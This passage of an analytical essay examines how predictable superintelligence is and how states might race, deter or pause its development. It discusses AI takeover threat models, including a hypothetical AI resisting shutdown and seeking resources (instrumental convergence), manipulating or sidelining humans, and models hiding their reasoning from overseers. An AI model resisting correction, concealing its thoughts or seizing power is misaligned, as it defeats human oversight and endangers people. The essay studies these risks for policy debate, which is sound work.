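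The analogy has two further limits. First, chess players start with equal armies, whereas humans would start with control of the power stations, the chips and the police, and a large advantage in skill does not guarantee victory from every starting position. Second, the formula makes the result predictable only when the gap in skill is wide. Between equals the expected score is 0.50, so if several superintelligences with opposed goals competed, we could not predict the winner from their intelligence. Bostrom thought economic rationality would still make some of their behaviour predictable, much as economists can say something about a market without knowing which firm will win.

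Gaps in skill can open quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that Go programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. So a forecaster who is right that a contest would be close today may not be right for long.

### Limits from physics and chaos

Some predictions hold regardless of what a superintelligence wants. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the writers Yampolskiy quotes, called it "ridiculous" to think that people cannot make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. No mind should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. A message between Earth and Mars takes at least three minutes, so minds on the two planets cannot share a thought faster than that.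 Bostrom went further and predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

These limits are reliable, but they allow nearly every outcome that anyone hopes for or fears. They also assume that the laws we know are right. Arbital's contributors ask why our generation should be the first to have the right laws, when nobody in the tenth century could have anticipated what people would do in the twentieth.

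Chaos sets a tighter limit on what a superintelligence could foresee. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 244 million (5^12), to the size of the disks. Nobody can predict the path further ahead than that, because nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom. Even a measurement a million times finer would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces.

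*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* includes an objection that builds on this: errors in any prediction accumulate until the prediction is useless, so past a certain point extra intelligence brings little benefit. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI plans a thousand steps ahead and each one goes as intended, but a weaker reason to doubt the AI's power. An agent that observes and reacts quickly needs much less foresight than one that must fix its plan in advance. A pinball player, for example, can't predict the ball's path but does well by watching it and using the flippers.

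A system can also be predictable at a large scale when its details are not. For example, a gauge can measure the pressure in a tyre without tracking each molecule of air. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied simple computer-generated patterns whose details nobody can predict without running the program step by step. They found that the large-scale behaviour of some of these patterns follows simpler rules that allow prediction. Human societies may or may not behave like this when something smarter is acting on them, because an intelligent agent, unlike a molecule, may deliberately exploit a small detail that a large-scale description leaves out.

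### A mathematical limit that turned out to be wrong

Mathematics seems to offer firmer limits, since some problems are hard for any computer. In *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*, a reply to a January 2022 newspaper article, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio expected machines smarter than humans to be possible but doubted that they would be wildly more intelligent. One of his reasons was that many computations run into "an exponential wall of difficulty", citing NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and design. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

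The best-known problem of this kind is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* switches can be set to on or off so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2^*n* steps. Faster methods exist, but if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, they can reduce the exponent only to some fixed fraction of *n*, so each added switch still multiplies the work by a constant factor. Computer scientists have used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too.

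In October 2026 an AI from OpenAI refuted it. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published another refutation, and an internal Claude model had found its core algorithm with no human input. These refutations removed the basis for hardness results that assumed the hypothesis.

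The new algorithms move the limit but don't remove it. They are "subexponential", which means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. As an invented example, suppose the exponent were *n* divided by log₂ *n*. With 1,000 switches, the faster method would take about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^301 for trying every setting. That is still too slow for any computer now in use. The question of whether 3-SAT has a truly fast method, known as P versus NP, remains open.

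Bengio's wall was therefore less steep than he thought, at least for 3-SAT. The mistake is easy to repeat, because people tend to treat unproved conjectures like theorems. Rice's theorem has a proof, so no future AI will overturn it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was only a conjecture that humans had tried and failed to refute for decades, which is weak evidence that a better mathematician would also fail.

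Computational complexity also limits intelligence less than it might seem. Hardness results concern worst cases and exact answers, while an airline needs only a good timetable for the flights it has. A superintelligence could face the same limits as everyone else and still be far better at finding good enough solutions to practical problems.

Arbital describes a stronger kind of unpredictability, "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which an agent can win using options that people couldn't have invented and wouldn't understand even if they saw them. The refutation surprised experts, but they understood it well enough to simplify it within days, so it does not qualify. The unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closer, though people could still check that the result was correct.

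### Instrumental convergence

Some of a superintelligence's behaviour may be predictable even if nobody knows its goal, because nearly any goal requires some of the same things. Stephen Omohundro proposed this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so without special precautions it would resist being switched off. It would also have a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better. Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that agents with very different final goals would share intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking and gaining resources.

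People already reason like this about human artefacts. In an example from Arbital, someone finds a giant alien machine. Its metal pipes and superconducting cables would suggest that it moved energy efficiently, and therefore that someone had designed it, even if no one could tell what it was for.

Yampolskiy goes too far in treating these intermediate goals as "universal" and in thinking that they may all reduce to a drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. Resources help only until the goal has been met. An AI whose goal is to prove one theorem has no use for a second data centre once it has proved it, although it might seek more computing power to be surer of the proof. And if an AI's goal includes accepting correction from its overseers, resisting shutdown works against that goal. Omohundro allows for this with the phrase "without special precautions". The prediction applies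 best to agents that plan far ahead and whose goals have no stopping point, so how well it holds depends on the kinds of AI that companies build.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers once relied on a more basic objection, that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, now places his earlier arguments in the bottom layer of the debate, which consists of arguments that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. The usual reply to this one is that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue needed no inner life to steer games towards winning positions. Its programmers could predict its results by treating it as if it wanted to win.

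In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) objects to a different step. He argues that Bostrom's disaster scenario requires an agent to improve its predictions of the world rapidly by modifying itself, and he rejects that possibility. He concludes that policymakers should worry instead about who can store and use data. If he is right that data limits prediction, an AI that wanted more power would first have to collect information from the outside world, which takes time and may be visible. That would slow the scenario down, but it doesn't show that the AI would lack a motive to seek power, and an AI with access to the world's existing records might need little more data.

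A superintelligence could also gain power without killing everyone. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why even an autonomous superintelligence that regards humans as a threat would exterminate them. It could instead negotiate with people, deter them, manipulate them or make itself indispensable. It could also leave the Earth, since the rest of the Solar System holds far more matter and energy. That option is less reassuring than it sounds, because leaving would require the Earth's factories and fuel, and an agent that always wants more would have little reason not to use the rest of the Earth's resources too. But Kornetzke is right that most of the other options end with humans alive and no longer in charge. Instrumental convergence is better support for a forecast that people would lose control than for a forecast that they would die.

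### Trends and base rates

A trend is a good guide as long as its causes stay the same. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, with people doing almost all the thinking. If machines did most of it, and companies could make more machines in months, we would have no particular reason to expect 3%. But some figures don't depend on how fast anyone thinks. Children will still take years to grow up, and some drug trials will still take years to finish. On the view that AI is a normal technology, slow adoption would also keep many economic trends going.

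Forecasters who use base rates also have to choose which past cases are similar. No invention has killed everyone. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of it happening in the next case at 1 in *n* + 2. The rule gives about 1% if AI follows 100 major inventions, and about 0.1% if it follows 1,000. But AI could also be compared to earlier cases of a more intelligent kind of creature arriving among less intelligent ones. Humans are the main example so far, and many other species did badly as a result. Forecasters can't tell from the data which comparison is right.

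People who think that history is no guide often rely on it. Vinge's main evidence was an analogy with the rise of humankind, and the comparison of the tenth century with the twentieth is a base rate for how often cleverer or better-informed people surprise others. People who hold this view reject only the use of short, recent data series from a period in which nothing smarter than humans existed. In that form, the broken trends reading is convincing if superintelligence arrives and takes over most research and management, but it gives no reason to ignore trends before then.

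### Between extinction and abundance

When the possible outcomes are far apart, a single forecast is nearly useless. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that the world economy will grow by 3% a year for a decade, and a 20% chance that it will double every year. After ten years it would be either 1.3 or 1,024 times its present size. The average is about 206 times, which is far from either outcome, while the median is 1.3 times, which leaves out the chance of an upheaval. A forecaster can still be useful by giving both outcomes and their probabilities.

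The claim that outcomes will be extreme is stronger, because it requires middling outcomes to be very unlikely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view of this kind, in which developers either fail to align AI with human goals and humanity permanently loses power, or succeed and use AI to solve the remaining problems. Forethought disagrees, partly because some decisions, such as agreements to share power, would have to be made before any aligned superintelligence exists to help with them. Even if alignment is solved, nearly all wealth could still go to a few people.

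Vinge himself described outcomes between survival and extinction. He thought extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and imagined human-equivalent minds kept as components of larger ones, some used only to process signals. At the optimistic end, he described a golden age with near-immortality, but warned that a mind that kept growing for thousands of years might have little in common with the person it once was. It isn't obvious whether that outcome counts as survival or extinction. The possible outcomes do vary widely, but the division into two is partly a product of how people label them.

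### What follows from not knowing

Ignorance alone doesn't support a high estimate of the risk, because the estimate then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which isn't evidence about AI. If the possible outcomes are survival and extinction, and nothing favours either, each gets 50%. Splitting survival into loss of control without extinction and continued human control lowers extinction to 33% by the same reasoning.

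Uncertainty doesn't justify calm either, because calm makes sense only if the risk is small, and that would also take evidence. Fortune reported that Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI takes control at "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and thought nearly all experts could agree on this. A range that wide is compatible with almost any policy. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that when considerations conflict and nothing shows how to weigh them, picking a single number can be arbitrary, and an indeterminate belief may be more reasonable.

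In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thinks human actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He says he is not claiming precision, and uses the figure to show that several fundamental debates remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

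Open debates alone would not justify 50%, for the reason just given, but Irving has other grounds. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks a superintelligence would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He thinks these are very close to the abilities companies deliberately train for, and that the latest models conceal their thoughts increasingly often. Others can test and dispute these claims about AI. The claims bear on whether a system could kill everyone, and showing that it would requires a separate argument.

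*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one school as believing that nobody can predict precisely what an escaped superintelligence would do, but that it would almost certainly end human civilisation. These beliefs are consistent, just as a spectator can expect Kasparov to win without knowing how. But the prediction of disaster has to rest on premises about the system's goals. Bensinger and colleagues, who work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that AI abilities don't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal.

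Someone who gives each of these four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 66% chance. At 80% a step, the result is 41%, and at 60% it is 13%. People who are fairly confident of each step can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion. The figures omit other routes to extinction, such as people using AI to make weapons, and any chance that governments prevent such a system from being built.

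Gowers describes himself as far too uncertain to defend any position, but he gives a reason to act that doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, whether the risk fell from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. This argument does require some idea of which actions reduce the risk. If nobody could predict anything about a superintelligence, safety research would be as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one, and so would doing nothing. People who urge precautions because "all bets are off" are therefore assuming that some things about a superintelligence can be predicted.

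### Agreements and institutions

Agreements can lapse without any new technology. The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's foreign debts in 1918, because the people who had promised to pay were no longer in power. The same could happen after superintelligence, if control passed to a machine or to a small group that had no need of courts. A superintelligence that obeyed the law, or served a government that did, could instead make contracts easier to enforce than they are today. So whether promises survive depends on who holds power and what they want, and intelligence matters here mainly because it could change who holds power.

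Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions, one of which is that the parties did not foresee the change. Governments that signed a treaty now, with superintelligence openly in mind, would find it hard to cite its arrival later as a reason to withdraw.

Institutions could also fail because they are too slow. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to raise problems far faster than human institutions are designed to handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that safety measures suited to a slow takeoff may become obsolete in a fast one. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can't respond to each change in a system that changes every month, but it can pass a general law in advance or give a regulator the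 power to act quickly.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects a change that is at least as large but more gradual. He thinks people will have to rebuild all human institutions, with no single moment when the old ones stop, and that this will be the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. He compares it to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one until philosophers could argue about whether it was still the same ship. On that account, a contract signed today might stay binding for years while the courts, banks and companies behind it gradually turned into something else.

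## Advantage, racing and deterrence between states

If old agreements survive only when those in power want them to, it matters who builds a superintelligence first. Many people who expect one soon think its first owner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this advantage as one the owner could also keep indefinitely. A government that accepts this reasoning has a motive to hurry, sabotage its rivals, or attack them before they finish.

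Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2014 book on superintelligence. It rests on four premises:

1. When superintelligence arrives, one project is well ahead of the others.
2. That project can turn its lead into military or economic power before the others catch up.
3. The others cannot copy or steal the system in the meantime.
4. The project controls what it has built.

Bostrom linked the first premise to the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any rival begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

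### The size of the lead

A lead of a few months can become much more valuable if research speeds up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. If a rival is six months behind when the leader's research accelerates, then by the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If automation only doubles or triples the speed of research, that progress would have taken 12 to 18 months.

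In both cases the rival is still only six months behind on the calendar, so the leader has six months to do something the rival cannot undo. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs at first. Some people wanted it to try, and Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes.

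### Turning a lead into power

The second premise is hardest to defend when rivals have nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not let any state safely invade a country whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A country that grew enormously rich through AI would face the same nuclear deterrent.

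To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country would need a near-perfect missile defence or an attack that destroyed every enemy weapon at once. Nobody could rehearse such an attack. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, the probability of destroying them all would be 0.99^200, or 13%. At 99.9% per launcher it would be 82%, leaving nearly a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation. The defender could also add decoys, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance.

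Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might find a way around these defences, for example by locating submarines and mobile launchers. They also describe "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for instance, destroy a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but not stop its missiles. Fearon has an answer to most such threats, but is not sure what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He thinks useful policy discussion is hard if people may imagine any power that physics allows. That is a good reason to set some imagined powers aside when choosing policies, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would lack them.

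Fearon's case is strongest for the first few years. A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, and an army has to learn to use the weapon. A six-month lead may be too short for that, even if the leader's AI is far better.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main premise for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. Such an advantage would have to defeat nuclear retaliation, so a government that believes a rival is about to achieve it has a strong reason to act first. If AI instead spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the winner gains much less and states have less reason to race.

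### Theft and control

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. A thief who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it, and can use it as soon as they have chips to run it on. By contrast, after Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that American projects probably won't be able to stop China from tracking their technical progress. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might even prefer to let the Americans reach superintelligence first, then steal the results and put them to better use.

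Theft would make the two sides equal only briefly. If the thief has a fifth of the owner's chips, it can run only a fifth as many AI researchers and experiments, so the owner pulls ahead again. The thief has to keep stealing, which gets harder if the first theft leads the owner to improve its security. The third premise therefore depends on both security and the distribution of chips.

The fourth premise matters most, because an owner who loses control of a superintelligence gains nothing from building it. It is also unclear who the owner would be. Private companies build the leading American models, and Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt whether the US government could control and use them. Patell and Guest reply that the government could buy what it needs, and that rivals may assume the companies have close links to the government even if there are none. A small group inside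 a company or government might also keep control for itself, in which case the country would lose despite building the superintelligence first.

### When racing stops paying

States may race even if they all think racing is dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly but never loses control of it. A state that races develops it faster, but if it wins, it has only an 85% chance of keeping control.

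In the simplest version, a safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 0. If either state loses control, both pay a cost *C*. A state's expected payoff is

P(it wins) × [*k* − (1 − *k*) × *C*] − P(rival wins) × (1 − *k*ʳ) × *C*,

where *k* is its own chance of keeping control and *k*ʳ is the rival's. Suppose the two states are equally capable, so each wins half the time if both make the same choice. With one of the paper's settings, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. The table applies the formula to three values of *C*.

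| This state | Its rival | Payoff if C = 1 | If C = 5 | If C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When losing control is only as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But if both race, each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that gives Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* its title. At *C* = 5, each state does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. At *C* = 10, pausing is better even if the rival races. Pausing becomes the better choice above *C* = 1.6 if the rival pauses and above *C* = 8.9 if it races.

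The same model gives the chance of keeping control at which racing stops being worthwhile. The next table uses the same 82% and assumes a racing rival has the same chance of keeping control.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Racing pays against a pausing rival if control is likelier than | Against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 53% |
| 5 | 94% | 78% |
| 10 | 96% | 86% |

A state therefore accepts much more risk when it thinks its rival is racing. At *C* = 5, it would tolerate a 22% chance of losing control, compared with 6% if the rival paused. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something similar, and contrast it with the three-in-a-million limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set on the chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere. A state with a pausing rival would set a limit that strict in this model only if it considered losing control about 130,000 times as bad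 as winning is good.

The results also depend on what a state loses by coming second. If a rival's safe win is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the switches fall to *C* = 0.8 and *C* = 5.9. Unequal states may make different choices. If the leader would win 88% of contests in which both states made the same choice, it would pause for any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, while the weaker state would race because taking risks is its best chance of overtaking.

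The model makes pausing look better than it may be. It assumes that pausing removes all risk, that one of the two states still builds a safe superintelligence afterwards, and that the delay does no harm. The 15% risk from racing is a rough figure that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys. Real governments do not know *C*, so they act on their beliefs about it, which may differ greatly between governments.

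### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon afterwards, and compared its military effect to the technological advantage of the coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991. He wanted much tighter security at the AI companies and expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that a comfortable lead would leave time to work on safety.

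Aschenbrenner's dates look much less unusual after the forecasts of November 2026. But private companies still lead the work, even though a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI in late 2024. The comparison with Iraq is also limited in an important way, because China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence too, but Fearon disputes this.

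The argument about safety has some force, since a state that is far ahead can slow down and still keep its lead. But it works only if the leader uses that lead to improve safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a weaker rival may respond to a pause by racing. A government that believes second place means subjugation will also find it hard to give up any of its lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

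Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American bid for monopoly because they think China would not wait for it to succeed. They expect a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power threatens to disable any project that might let the other dominate. Such a project threatens rivals if its owner loses control of it, and also if its owner keeps control. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

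- Spies learn what a rival's project is doing.
- Insiders or hackers covertly corrupt its training data or weights.
- Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of its data centres.
- Missiles destroy the data centres.
- The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

A state could try to protect its project by putting data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They instead recommend building exposed data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, and adds that the threat alone could lead countries to restrain themselves.

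*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threats are not credible, that intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable, and that nobody has defined what would trigger an attack. These problems make MAIM much weaker than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power has to respond to an attack that everyone can see, while a government under MAIM has to strike first, against a rival that has attacked nobody, based on intelligence about that rival's AI progress.

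Speed makes the trigger even harder to define. If AI research accelerates itself, a project could go from harmless to unstoppable in less time than a rival needs to notice, confirm the evidence and decide. A cautious government would then strike early, when the evidence was weakest. Sabotage also only delays a project. If a corrupted training run sets the target back three months, the attacker has to find a new way to break in every three months, against defenders who are now looking for sabotage.

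Mueller also points out that threats of retaliation do little to prevent covert attacks, which are hard to trace, but that attacks small enough to hide may do little damage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which both countries would gain most from cooperating but end up sabotaging each other if they play only one round. Adding shared dangers such as misaligned AI to the game could make cooperation possible.

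Other researchers at RAND want countries to prepare for the danger without threatening anyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to cripple and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who is ahead. These measures are useful even if superintelligence is decades away, a considerable advantage over a policy that depends on knowing when to bomb a data centre.

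### Preventive war and false beliefs

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could provoke one and concludes that war is unlikely. They think a country that has AGI is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than another country is to attack to prevent one. According to the newsletter Import AI, they consider four factors: how far the balance of power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker could lose, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway.

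The first and last of these are beliefs about the future, and leaders can act on them even when they are wrong. Suppose a government values avoiding domination by a rival at 100. It thinks an attack would halve the chance of domination but would cost 10, including the risk of escalation. Attacking seems worthwhile if

½ × probability of domination × 100 > 10,

or if the probability is above 20%. A government that believes it is 30% has a reason to attack. If the true probability is 1%, the attack gains 0.5 and costs 10, but the government learns that too late or never.

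An early date makes this mistake more likely. If a government expects a rival to build superintelligence in fifteen years, it can negotiate, catch up, or collect better intelligence. If it expects the rival to succeed next spring, it may see waiting as giving up its last chance to act. Fearon likewise thinks shorter timelines could cause more panicked decisions.

False beliefs can also make states rush, even without an attack. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany never came close, but the United States had a bomb by 1945. A false report that a rival is near superintelligence could similarly lead a government to spend more and test less, and so bring about superintelligence sooner.

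Warning governments about AI could make an attack more likely. Burdette and Demelash found that attacks are most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Leaders who hear only that superintelligence is coming soon may assume all four. An accurate warning would include the doubts about nuclear deterrence, theft and control, which make both racing and striking first less attractive.

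In their chapters for RAND, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period of guessing about rivals, so a fast and open race might be safer. Brundage argues that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. The current race is fast but not open. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, and foreign governments have even less reason than the American public to trust the published summary.

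Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by ensuring that using AI to destroy their independence would be impossible or would bring serious penalties. They admit that such promises are hard to believe, because a penalty that looks large today may do little to deter a country with overwhelming power, and the next government may want different things from the one that promised. But rivals who are already unsure whether domination is possible may need only a little reassurance to decide against war.

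### The United States and China in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries were still competing when they held more talks in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they had held a dialogue on AI even though President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. After meeting in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Axios described it as a channel for AI incidents. According to China's account, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, the countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

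The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. In the interview quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he added that superintelligence should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

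*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the Chinese record gives little detail. Voice of America reported that the military agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. Even if both countries honour the agreement, it limits how they use AI in war but not how fast they build it, so a company could start an intelligence explosion without breaking it. The incident channel may be more useful because a government could use it to explain that a cyberattack came from a runaway model and was not sabotage, although the other side would still have to believe the explanation.

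Meanwhile, the United States tightened its chip controls. A rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used such centres abroad to access chips they could not import. The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes it easier for the leader to pause but gives the weaker state more reason to take risks. It also makes stealing a finished AI model more attractive.

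China's public warnings about AI changed during the autumn. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that in September China dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers mostly saw AI as powerful but governable. Then, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay may reflect only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down.

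jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence, and IAPS found more doubt among influential people in China than in the United States that language models will lead there. If Chinese leaders share these doubts, they have little reason to attack American data centres, since they do not expect anything decisive to come out of them. They also have little reason to pause, because they see less danger of losing control. If they came to believe the November forecasts, they would have more reason to do either.

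## Slowing down, preparing early, or leaving problems to later machines

People who think superintelligence could arrive in 2027 disagree about what to do before then. Some want AI companies to pause or slow down, some want governments to prepare for the changes that would follow, and some would leave most of those problems to a trustworthy superintelligence. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, names three things that make AI development safer: better safety methods, better measurement of risk, and the ability to hold back. Holding back mainly gives people time to improve the other two, and if they don't use that time, a pause only postpones the danger.

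### The case for a pause

When Lifland and colleagues published their November forecasts, they also called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that a misaligned one would design its successors. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing before negotiations begin, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, it recommends that American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing. It also argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the plan probably needs China's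 agreement.

Christiano wants a narrower pause. He told Patel that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, a company that saw its own models going wrong could no longer slow down. If his 10% chance of a takeover within a year assumes the same pace as his one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time, he expects a takeover within the year in somewhat under a third of the cases where superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a higher figure from the same case, a 50% chance of disaster, with no one-year limit, if companies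 press ahead as fast as they can.

The most detailed plan for an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by one of the contributors, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin". Life in the scenario still changes very fast, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

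Plan A predates the November forecasts. If the starting point is 2027 instead of 2030, the two governments have about a year to agree, whereas the first talks on limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles took two and a half years. That is a good argument for pausing before negotiating, but companies would then have to stop long before they knew whether China would.

### What a pause could cost

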